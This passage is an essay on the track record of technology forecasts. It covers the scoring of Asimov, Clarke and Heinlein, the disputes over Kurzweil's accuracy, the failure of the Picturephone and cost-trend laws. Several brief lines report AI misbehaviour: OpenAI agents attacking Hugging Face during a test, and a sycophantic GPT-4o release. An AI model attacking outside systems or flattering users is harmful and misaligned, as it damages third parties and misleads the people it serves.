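which is far worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser compares Kahn and Wiener with untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure. Kahn and Wiener did much worse than that. In their defence, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this to refer to their broad scenarios of world politics, since the lists are hard to read as anything except predictions.

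### Three science fiction writers outside their fiction

Holden Karnofsky took up the same question while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics often replied that nobody can foresee the distant future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he describes looking for people who had thought about technology but were not famous for having been right. He half remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and found Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

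He then commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score their predictions. Arb ignored the fiction and collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. It used text searches and manual reading to find anything that looked like a prediction about technology. Contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous. The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for every error they found.

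Karnofsky counted only predictions made at least thirty years ahead, and 458 of these were graded. He left out the ambiguous ones when he calculated hit rates. In the last column of the table, they count as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, ambiguous left out | Hit rate, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
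| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky rounds up when he describes Asimov as getting about half right and Heinlein as "closer to 35%". Even so, both scores are well above zero, and some of the correct predictions are impressive. After visiting the New York World's Fair in 1964, Asimov wrote an article imagining the fair of 2014. He predicted that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected cars and trucks to travel a foot or two above the ground.

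Heinlein's record is much worse than the table suggests, because many of his correct predictions were safe, such as that nobody would travel through time. He forecast that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere that medicine would have conquered colds, cancer and tooth decay. Arb could mark seventeen of his difficult predictions as right or wrong, and only one of them was right.

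The writers were more accurate about what machines would be able to do than about how technology would affect the economy and culture. Asimov got 73% of his predictions about capabilities right, Clarke 51% and Heinlein 41%. For economic and cultural effects, their rates work out to 32%, 40% and 19%. GM's automated highway had shown the same gap.

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how surprising it would have been when the author made it, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend to support it. Heinlein's difficult predictions failed more often than his others, as one would expect, but Clarke got 58% of his difficult predictions right and only 45% of the rest, and Asimov got 48% and 42%. The number of predictions is small, so these differences may be due to chance. They may also be due to hindsight, because the raters judged difficulty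 after the predictions had succeeded or failed, and a claim such as Asimov's about phones may look more prescient because it came true.

Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three writers were not great at prediction but "weren't terrible either". Karnofsky calls their record fine. He thinks they guessed off the cuff, without weighing evidence or giving probabilities, but still made many detailed predictions that came true decades later. People who forecast AI today survey researchers, spend thousands of hours on reports and train themselves in calibration, so he expects them to do better. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but doesn't think this means they had nothing useful to say.

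His argument works best for his own purpose of deciding whether a drastic change deserves attention, since a 40% chance is enough to act on. An investor choosing which year to build a factory can't do much with a forecast that fails more often than it succeeds. His claim about effort is also weaker than his claim about the writers, because Kahn and Wiener had a research institute's resources and years to work on the problem, yet their 45% is almost the same as Asimov's and Clarke's.

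### A harsher marker

In 2022 a software engineer published a much harsher review of futurists' predictions. To avoid choosing the best or worst himself, he drew his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, then scored those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to judge. Patrick Dixon, a British writer on business trends, scored highest, with 10% of his predictions correct. Kurzweil scored 7%. Michio Kaku, an American physicist whose 1997 book *Visions* drew on interviews with more than 150 scientists, scored 3% on the part of it that the engineer read. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill made few predictions that can be judged yet, and he found hardly any of those correct. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who sold millions of books, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score.

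His stricter rules explain some of the gap between these scores and Arb's. He judged each prediction as written, and if it joined several claims with "and", he counted it as right only if all of them were true. He counted near misses as wrong. He did not score statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them false, whereas Arb gave some of these full credit. Arb also marked as right a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting.

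He was generous in one respect, giving credit for a correct outcome even when the author's reason was wrong. Dixon correctly predicted that software would always have bugs, but he thought this would be because programmers would be too busy rewriting everything for each new chip. If the cause had to be right too, Dixon would have scored below 10%.

The scoring rules can't explain all of the gap. The three science fiction writers still got 37% right when every near miss was counted as wrong. The engineer thought the writers had done better than the futurists in his sample, although he would have marked down or thrown out many of their hits. But he marked his sample alone, while Albright had eight judges, and another reader using the same rules could have reached different totals.

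### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Kurzweil, 1999) contains separate sets of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure his admirers often repeat.

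Some of his marks depend on unusual definitions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted a phone in a shirt pocket as an example. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. The original text gives that reading some support, since it mentions devices that make phone calls and give directions.

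Even the number of predictions is uncertain. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* prints another of Kurzweil's self-assessments, in which he counted only 108 predictions in the same book and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, which would put the combined share at 94%. Other futurists who mark their own work also do well. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines, a professional futurist, gives himself 66% correct and 22% essentially correct.

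Independent markers have given Kurzweil lower scores. In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers on the web forum LessWrong to judge the predictions for 2009. Karnofsky reports that they rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. One volunteer explains in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* why even this may overstate Kurzweil's accuracy. He had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks just for predicting that most local roads would stay ordinary.

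A follow-up in 2020 covered his predictions for 2019. According to Karnofsky, 52% were flatly false, and the false or weakly false outnumbered the true or weakly true by almost three to one. The engineer objected that these figures pool ratings from people who chose which predictions to rate. When he looked at each prediction's average rating instead, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true", while 32 were at the "false" end.

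The engineer's own 7% comes from a different list. One of Kurzweil's business partners had cited a Wikipedia page in support of the 86%, and the engineer found that 4 of the 59 predictions on it were correct. Adding three doubtful cases would have made it 7 out of 62, or 11%. But the page mixes predictions from several books, with target dates from 1985 to 2019, and Kurzweil had claimed 86% only for the 2009 set. The low score makes the page poor evidence for his claim, but it doesn't mean the 86% should have been 7%, because the two figures measure different predictions and, by most accounts, the 2019 set was less accurate.

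### One prediction, marked twice

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "there will be computer displays that project images directly onto the eyes". A critic marked this as false, but Kurzweil replied that it was true and that he had not said such displays would be common. The American company Microvision made them, the Japanese company NEC had shown glasses that sent images to the retina, and some US Army units had used the technology for years.

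Under a lenient rule that only requires the displays to exist in 2009, Kurzweil's prediction was correct. But by that rule, it was already true when he published it. Engineers at the University of Washington had built a display that scanned images onto the retina in the early 1990s, and military pilots already had displays in their helmets. The prediction therefore had a base rate of about 100% and deserves no credit as a forecast.

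Kurzweil's book describes how life will have changed by 2009, so a strict marker assumes that he meant to predict something new. On that reading, ordinary people should have been using the displays by then, and hardly anyone was. The engineer marked a nearly identical prediction, about displays built into glasses, as wrong. He didn't count limited uses because pilots already had such displays in 1999.

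The prediction is correct under the lenient rule, but that rule also makes it trivial. It is more interesting when marked strictly, though it is then wrong. Neither marker has made a factual error. A forecaster could have avoided the dispute by writing that at least a million Americans would own such a display by the end of 2009.

### Military forecasts

Armies plan their equipment decades ahead, so they should be a good place to look for evidence that careful long-range forecasting does better than casual guessing. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory examined forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and reported that their accuracy was "respectably high". The forecasts came from several authors, so the result doesn't depend on one person's luck.

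Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts is the best evidence that forecasts over twenty or thirty years can succeed, but its findings are hard to apply to other fields. Armies keep weapons for a long time. The main American tank in 2020 had entered service in 1980, and a forecaster who assumed that most equipment would stay in service and gradually improve would have been right about a good deal. Armies also fund what they forecast. If a general staff expects small drones by 2020 and funds them for twenty years, its forecast is partly a plan, as GM's forecast of motorways was. Kott and Perconti also finished their study before the forecasts' target date.

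They call for a system for continuously making and checking such forecasts, and warn that it will work less well if different groups use methods that can't be compared, as has already happened with the scores for civilian futurists.

### What the two camps disagree about

The dispute is partly about what to count. Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. The engineer found only the book-sized ones and marked the whole sentence wrong. Someone who split it into four predictions would have given him one out of four, and someone who asked whether computers had become small and varied would have given him full marks. Splitting also makes a sample look larger than it is. A forecaster who makes twenty predictions that all depend on faster chips has really made one, and will look very accurate or very inaccurate depending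 on whether chips get faster.

Arb's data include a similar dispute about Heinlein, who wrote in 1949 that a giant radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this as right, because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. A reader objected that Heinlein had clearly meant a central computer flying the planes. Arb paid the reader $10 and changed the mark to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was clearly wrong. Karnofsky's calculation excludes ambiguous predictions, so the change removed a correct prediction from the count but did not add an incorrect one.

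A more important question is how obvious the predictions were when people made them. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets when the engineer reviewed him, mostly by betting against people who expected something drastic. That is an excellent record, but it would not have told anyone to expect the smartphone. One way to adjust for this is to measure how much of the possible improvement over the base rate a forecaster achieved:

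skill = (h − b) / (1 − b)

Here h is the hit rate and b is the base rate for the same predictions. A score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the base rate, and 1 is perfect. If a well-informed person in 1967 would have expected 10% of Kahn and Wiener's innovations to arrive by 2000, their 45% hit rate gives a respectable score of 0.39. With a base rate of 40%, the score would be only 0.08.

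Nobody knows which figure is right, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 items. Muehlhauser gives this as one reason the results are hard to assess, along with the vague wording of many forecasts and doubt about how far the book was meant to predict anything. Karnofsky cites two academic papers that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and says such numbers mean little without a sense of how hard the predictions were. Judging difficulty afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that China would be a powerful economic player by 2009, and some readers of Armstrong's results called this obvious. Another replied that China could have stagnated, as Japan did after economists had predicted for years that it would overtake the United States.

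The evaluators also treat late predictions differently. Albright's panel could rate a forecast "Not Yet", but a forecast counted as a failure if most judges gave it that rating. Kurzweil counts a prediction as essentially correct if it comes true a few years late, on the grounds that he was writing about decades. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

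Whether a delay matters depends on what the forecast is for. A government preparing for a new technology may welcome a warning that comes ten years too early. But Kurzweil says he took up forecasting to time his own inventions, because most inventions fail through bad timing and not because they don't work. By that standard, a forecast that is several years off has failed. He also moved some of his dates. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over that decade, and by 2016 he was giving 2029 as the date.

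How accurate futurists appear also depends on whose predictions people check. Wikipedia's list favours people who became famous as futurists, and a writer who predicts unlimited lifespans attracts more attention than one who predicts slightly better hearing aids, so the engineer's sample is probably less accurate than futurists in general. Choosing the Big Three may bias the results the other way. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their stories, but readers may have kept admiring those stories partly because the ideas in them aged well. The engineer also praised several people whose forecasts had turned out well, but admitted that he had picked them from memory.

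Kott and Perconti avoided some of this selection bias by taking forecasts from many authors in one field. Researchers could extend their approach to civilian technology by scoring every dated prediction in, say, ten years of an engineering journal, including those by people who never became known for their predictions.

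## Why dated forecasts fail where undated warnings can succeed

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how people would live with them. For a machine to enter everyday use, it must work, buyers must be able to afford it, the law must allow it, and people must want it. A dated forecast of everyday use is right only if all of this happens by the given date. A conditional warning comes true if someone builds the machine and the failure follows, in any year and whether or not the machine sells.

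### Five conditions for everyday use

The chance that people will use a new device daily by a given year is the product of the probabilities of each required condition, given that the earlier ones hold. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Chance, if the earlier conditions hold | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The device works | 80% | 80% |
| Ordinary buyers can afford it | 50% | 40% |
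| The law permits it | 60% | 24% |
| People want it | 70% | 17% |
| All of this happens by the date | 60% | 10% |

Each condition has at least an even chance, yet the forecast has only about a 10% chance of coming true. An engineer who thinks only about the first row will say 80%. If the true chance is 10%, the average Brier score is 0.58 for a forecast of 80% and 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. For the forecast to have an even chance, each condition would need a probability of about 87%.

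The same method can make a forecast look too unlikely. A sceptic can split any plan into twenty steps and multiply their probabilities to get a number close to zero. But success at one step often makes later ones more likely. For example, a cheap device attracts buyers, who then press governments to permit it. A forecaster who forgets this will set the later percentages too low. There may also be several routes to the same result, and the table covers only one.

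### The Picturephone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, exhibited a video telephone called the Picturephone at the 1964 New York World's Fair. Visitors could use it to see and talk to people at Disneyland in California. Sound & Vision's *Flashback to 1964* quotes an account of long queues at both ends.

The device worked, but the picture was crude. A later model had a black-and-white screen about five inches square, with half as many lines as a television. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll (1992) called the technology an impressive success and the service a market failure.

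Price was an obvious obstacle. In 1964 AT&T opened public videophone booths in New York, Chicago and Washington and charged $16 to $27 for a three-minute call, or roughly $170 to $280 in today's money. According to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*, only about 70 people tried them in the first six months. AT&T had closed the booths by 1968. The service was expensive partly because the picture used about 300 times as much of the network's capacity as the sound, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. The 1970 version also needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile.

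AT&T tried again in July 1970, installing 38 sets at eight companies in Pittsburgh. TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020) reports that network problems prevented a planned launch in New York. Customers paid $150 for installation and $160 a month, which included only thirty minutes of calls. AT&T officials forecast 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s.

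A year after the Picturephone's launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. AT&T later cut the monthly charge to $75 and raised the allowance to 45 minutes, but the service never had more than 453 customers. The company gave up on national marketing in 1973. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* puts the cost of development at $500 million.

The law was no obstacle to the Picturephone, and AT&T already owned the network. It is harder to judge whether people wanted one. Noll found that people liked the invention but did not want to use it themselves, and he thought the failure had little to do with technology or cost. Some people objected that callers would see them at home. AT&T's promoters answered that anyone could easily turn the picture off, but that removed the feature that distinguished the Picturephone from an ordinary telephone.

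A video telephone is useless until the people its owner wants to call have one too. With 33 sets in Pittsburgh, there were only 528 possible pairs of callers, and AT&T had not yet provided the long-distance service it promised. With 100,000 sets, there would have been about five billion pairs. The poor response to a service with 33 sets is therefore weak evidence of how people would have responded to one with 100,000.

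Later events suggest that cost mattered more than Noll thought. Video calls became ordinary once people carried phones that already had a camera, a screen and an internet connection, so a call cost almost nothing extra. The Invention & Technology article, written when internet calls were still new, made the opposite mistake to AT&T's. It joked that the Picturephone would always be the technology of the future and argued that most people did not want to see the person they were talking to.

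WHYY's *A look at predictions from the 1964 World's Fair* lists the Picturephone among the things the fair got right. That is reasonable if the prediction was that people would one day see the person they called. But AT&T's officials had forecast how many subscribers the Picturephone would have in 1975, and even at its peak it had less than half of one per cent of that number.

### Other reasons forecasts miss

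Forecasters often extrapolate from whichever technology is improving fastest at the time. In the mid-1930s a new airliner cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and by the late 1950s a jet cruised at almost 600. If speeds had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would have reached about 1,800 miles an hour by 1980 and more than 5,000 by 2002. Instead, they still fly at about the speed they did in 1960. Concorde, the best-known exception, retired in 2003. Flying faster than sound burns much more fuel and makes a boom that people on the ground dislike.

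The technology writer Dan Wang reviewed a collection of predictions that *Popular Mechanics* printed up to 1970, and several of them rely on this kind of projection. In 1950 the chemist Irving Langmuir told the magazine that there was no fundamental reason people could not travel at 2,000 to 5,000 miles an hour through a vacuum tube. A year later the magazine described a two-seat personal helicopter that would land on a lawn. At the 1964 fair, during the space race, exhibitors promoted jet packs and colonies on the Moon.

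A forecaster can also identify a real need but wrongly predict what will meet it. In 1938 *Popular Mechanics* expected radio to deliver a newspaper to a machine in the home each morning. People now receive news electronically at home, but over the internet. Scientists in the magazine proposed making food from coal and fat from petroleum (1926), powdered grass (1940) and sawdust flour (1962). Wang thinks they overestimated the public's enthusiasm. These foods also had to compete with the ordinary food that farmers kept producing in large amounts.

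Hugo Gernsback, a pioneer of science fiction, made a similar mistake about the Picturephone. He had put a video telephone in a 1911 story set in 2660 and was still defending the idea in 1964. He expected merchants to use it to sell goods. People now often shop through screens, but they mostly look at photographs and text instead of a live shopkeeper.

Forecasters also neglect institutions. GM's proposed "Autoline" of 1965 would have sent cars along an automated lane almost bumper to bumper at 50 miles an hour. GM could build the equipment for its own cars, but others would have had to lay the control cable, persuade rival manufacturers to use the same system and decide who would pay after a crash. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* finds that adoption of even small devices, such as heat pumps, depends on non-technical factors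 that vary from country to country.

Forecasts about nuclear power combined several of these errors. Wang suggests that many 1950s predictions failed because they depended on nuclear plants supplying very cheap energy. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They also note that making power stations cleaner and safer raised costs, and those requirements came from governments and the public as much as from engineers.

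Farmer and Lafond list vested interest and herding, the habit of staying close to other people's opinions, among the reasons that experts' forecasts can be biased. Forecasters may therefore favour dramatic predictions when they write for the public and cautious ones when they have to convince a committee of colleagues. A magazine can sell copies with a picture of a helicopter in every garage, and hardly any reader will check twenty years later. But the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for forecasting an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast.

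### Following a cost trend

Forecasters do better when they have a measured trend to follow. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published a study of the cost of building aeroplanes. Wright's law, which grew out of it, states that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage every time the total number ever made doubles:

cost = c₁x^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative production and b sets how fast the cost falls. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of x, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, makers have produced 1,024 units, and a product whose first unit cost $1,000 costs about $107, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.107. Each doubling requires as many new units as have already been made, so each further 20% reduction takes twice as many new units as the one before.

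*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law and other formulas on 62 technologies, fitting each formula to the data available at various past dates and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, came close behind, because production of most things grows exponentially and the two laws then give nearly the same answer. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found that the two laws performed almost equally well, using data on 51 products.

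Wright's law relates the cost of a product to the total number of units made, so a forecaster who wants to name the year it will reach a given cost must separately forecast production. Ten doublings of cumulative production take twenty years if each doubling takes two years, but fifty if each takes five.

The Picturephone shows why forecasting production can be the harder part. Growing from about 500 sets to 100,000 would have taken 7.6 doublings. If each doubling had cut the cost by 20% and AT&T had passed on the saving, the monthly charge would have fallen from $160 to about $29. Customers might have found that affordable, but AT&T needed many of them to reach that price, and few would pay the original one.

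Projections also depend on what forecasters choose to measure. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, finds that different but defensible versions of the law can give very different projections from the same learning rate. For example, if only half of a product's cost falls with experience and the rest stays fixed, ten doublings of cumulative production at a 20% learning rate reduce the total cost to 55% of its original level instead of 11%.

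The usual alternative is to ask experts for a range of likely costs, a method known as expert elicitation. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies by checking forecasts from various past years against the costs observed in 2019. The ranges from models based on time or production contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. This fits a wider pattern described in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis et al., 2021), in which experts are often seriously overconfident and give ranges that miss the truth too often.

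In five of the six cases, costs fell further than either the models or the experts had predicted. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy and markets had changed the whole energy sector. The same policies affected several of the technologies at once, so the six cases provide fewer than six independent tests. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from CMCC, a research institute involved in the work, adds that no forecast extended more than ten years ahead. Meng and colleagues did not conclude that models are better than experts in most cases.

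Models also need past data, which a new technology doesn't have. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues worked around this by asking experts to rate how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customized, then using the ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. When they tested the method on past costs for two kinds of solar power and for onshore wind, the projected ranges overlapped the real ones by 83 to 100%. The experts seem to have judged these technical characteristics well, even though experts often forecast prices badly.

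Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found a similar split between methods in a broader collection of more than 300 forecasts. Expert forecasts predicted the most events that did happen, while quantitative methods were most accurate about when events would happen. Of the nine attributes examined, only the forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) traces the work to a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. That study also warned against forecasts without dates, measurements or testable events.

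The comparison isn't entirely fair to experts, because the quantitative forecasts probably covered more predictable subjects. A forecaster can extrapolate a trend only for something that people already make and measure. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. That seems to contradict the long history of machines that arrived decades late, but a judge can't calculate how late an event is until it happens. The data therefore leave out predictions that still haven't come true, such as a private plane for the average person.

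### Why computing was easier than transport

In Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations, the forecasts about computers and communication were the most accurate. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not determine why from their data. Cost trends explain much of the difference. In the periods that Farmer and Lafond studied, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year and that of hard disk storage by about 44%, while the cost of American cars fell by about 8%. The cost of petrol did not clearly fall, and nuclear electricity became about 14% more expensive each year.

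Computing's advantage lies in how fast its costs fell, not in how smoothly, since Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster tended to fluctuate more. A rapid fall in cost makes up for errors elsewhere in the chain. Suppose a forecaster expects people to pay twice as much for a new device as they actually will. At the transistor's rate, costs halve in about 1.4 years, so the device arrives only 1.4 years late. At the car's rate, it would arrive almost nine years late.

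Nagy and colleagues found that information technology improves along the same kind of curve as other products, only faster. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), the cost of Ford's Model T also followed Wright's law quite well for a time. But cars can't shrink a thousandfold and still do their job, as transistors can, because they have to carry people. Vehicles also need roads, fuel and insurance, and regulators control them more tightly because a faulty one can kill people.

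In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright points out that the trends in computing were already visible in 1967. Cheaper components allowed more people to experiment, and their work kept the trend going, whereas individuals could not experiment with motorways at home. Similarly, Wang's impression is that most *Popular Mechanics* predictions after 1950 failed, except those about communications, though he warns that his source is a picture book and not a systematic sample. Even in communications, people did not foresee mobile phones, the internet or modern software.

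### A warning can wait

In 1948 Harold Osborne, an AT&T engineer, predicted that everyone would be given a telephone number for life and a watch-like device with a screen that showed a friend's face in colour and three dimensions. He gave no date. People still change their numbers and the picture is usually flat, but most readers today would call him broadly right. Officials at his company predicted a more modest version of the same idea by specific dates, and they were wrong.

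A prediction is much more likely to come true if it has no deadline. Suppose engineers have a 3% chance each year of building a certain machine. The chance that they first build it between ten and twenty years from now is only 19%, so a forecast that names that decade will probably fail. An undated warning about the same machine comes true whenever they build it, and the chance that they do so within the next century is 95%.

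A warning that says only that something "can" happen is easier still to get right, because one case is enough to confirm it. If each machine of a certain kind has an independent 1% chance of a particular failure, the chance that at least one of 300 fails that way is 95%. Such a warning can also come true without a market for the machines. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company test, so public demand and price made no difference.

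These advantages make a warning less useful for planning. A government official who read Wiener's 1960 paper had good reason to worry about machines that act too fast for people to interrupt, but couldn't tell whether to hire inspectors that year or sixty years later. By contrast, Farmer and Lafond estimated from data up to 2013 that solar panels had only about a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. A power company can use that estimate when it decides what to build.

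Like an undated warning, Wright's law predicts what will follow if people make enough of something, but not when they will. But like a dated forecast, it gives a number, so it can clearly fail once production reaches the stated level.

### Authors who made both kinds of claim

Several authors made both dated forecasts and conditional warnings, so we can compare the two kinds of claim while holding talent and knowledge constant. Asimov got fewer than half of his scored long-range predictions right, yet his story "Liar!" anticipated the harm a machine can do by telling people what they want to hear. Bel Geddes got four of his six forecasts for 1960 wrong but was right that new roads can attract the traffic that fills them.

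Heinlein had the worst record of the three science fiction writers. But in "Solution Unsatisfactory" (1941), four years before Hiroshima, he described the United States ending the war in Europe with a radioactive weapon and then facing a rival that has it too. He was wrong about the weapon, which was a dust instead of a bomb, and about the military dictatorship that takes over the world to control it. But he also warned that no country can feel safe while another might have a weapon against which there is no defence, and the nuclear arms race followed for much the same reason.

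Some dated forecasts did succeed. In 1960, Wiener reported an estimate that chess programs would reach master level in ten to twenty-five years, and a program called Belle did so in 1983. In his article on the world's fair of 2014, Asimov expected robots to exist but to be neither common nor very good, which was about right. Both forecasts were about what machines could do, so they depended less on prices, laws or customers.

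The comparison is biased towards the warnings, because Arb Research counted the writers' failed predictions but nobody has counted their failed warnings. The examples still show that a writer can understand how a machine might fail and have little idea when anyone will build it.

### Whether a claim without a date predicts anything

Critics can object that an undated warning predicts nothing, because there is no date by which it can be proved wrong. Anyone who warns that bridges can fall down will be right sooner or later. If the machine an author warns about doesn't appear, the author can tell critics to keep waiting, and if it appears and behaves well, the author can say it isn't powerful enough yet.

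The objection holds for a warning that names only a bad outcome, such as machines turning on people, but it is weaker when the warning names a cause, because engineers can test the cause once they have a suitable machine. To test Wiener's warning about the bottle factory, they could give a learning system a score that matches what they want only up to a point, let the system improve, and see whether the results get worse. If capable systems passed many such tests, the warning would lose most of its credibility. An author can make such results harder to dismiss by stating in advance what kind of machine would count.

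A warning can also be useful before anyone knows whether it is true. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) counts a forecast as successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. If a warning leads a developer to spend $1 million testing for a design fault that would cost $100 million, and there is a 5% chance that the fault exists and the test finds it in time to fix it, the test prevents an average of $5 million in losses. This calculation doesn't need a date for the failure.

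Developers can't test for everything that writers have imagined. If each test cost $1 million, testing for 600 warnings would cost $600 million, so developers have to choose which warnings to test for, and they can't test for a vague one. Even a specific warning may have no effect. In Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a robot tells people what they want to hear. Eighty-four years later, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy.

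## Whether builders have forecast better than outsiders

The AT&T officials who forecast a million Picturephones by 1980 knew the equipment better than anyone outside the company, yet their figure was more than 2,000 times too high. But Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, made one of the best long-range forecasts on record.

### What builders know

In a March 1878 letter to investors in a new British telephone company, Alexander Graham Bell described cables that would link homes, shops and factories to a central office, where staff could connect any two of them. He expected wires to join the central offices of different cities later, so that people could talk across a country. Most customers then rented telephones in pairs to connect two fixed places, such as a shop and its warehouse. But the first commercial exchange had opened in Connecticut two months before the letter,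 so the local part of Bell's forecast extended something that already existed. The long-distance part took longer, and the American transcontinental line began operating in 1915, according to Elon University.

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool reviewed decades of predictions about the telephone and found good forecasts where people had combined technical and market analysis. Bell did both in his letter. He understood how a central office could connect callers, and he pointed out that anyone could use a telephone without training, whereas a telegraph needed a skilled operator. Journalists and reformers, not the developers or experts on policing, predicted that the telephone would defeat crime.

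A builder can also make its own forecast come true. According to Elon University, Bell's system grew from nearly 600,000 telephones in 1900 to 5.8 million in 1910, and AT&T had a near monopoly by 1907. When a company in that position predicts more telephone lines, it is partly describing its own construction plans, as General Motors was with its motorways.

Gordon Moore's 1965 projection also combined knowledge with control. Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of microchips, and later co-founded Intel. He tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest to produce, and found that it had roughly doubled every year since 1959. Chips in 1965 had about 60 components, so he projected about 65,000 by 1975, after ten more doublings. In 1975 he reported that the most complex chips had roughly matched his projection, but he slowed his forecast to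 a doubling every two years. Over ten years, the old rate would produce 32 times as many components as the new one. His 1965 article also predicted home computers and portable personal communication devices, but gave no dates for them.

Moore's projection later became a target. From the 1990s, chip makers published joint roadmaps setting out how small and dense their products should be each year, so equipment suppliers knew what to have ready. Luu, the software engineer who gave Kurzweil a score of 7%, recalls that companies raced to beat the roadmap, and that for a while chips improved even faster than Moore's law. The prediction was at least partly self-fulfilling, and its accuracy reflects the industry's coordination as well as Moore's reasoning.

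Luu also writes that around 2000, Kurzweil, working from a graph, took the unusually fast progress in chips as a sign that growth itself was accelerating. Chip engineers generally expected the burst to be temporary, and they expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Lecturers discussed this openly in undergraduate classes. Kurzweil was an inventor, but he was an outsider on this subject because he did not invent chips.

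Luu found that insiders were generally more accurate than futurists. He judged correct half of the predictions by Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google. He thought Microsoft's early leaders had an uncanny sense of which technologies would matter, although their timing was too vague to score. But he chose these people from memory, and insiders who guessed badly are easier to forget.

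Builders can also lose money when they forecast badly. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* argues that a company makes an implicit forecast whenever it adopts a new technology or stays with an old one, and that investors punish bad choices. The paper cites Apple's success with music players, phones and tablets, though Apple is a convenient example because it survived. Financial penalties may eventually remove bad forecasters, but they did not stop AT&T from spending heavily on the Picturephone.

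### The planning fallacy

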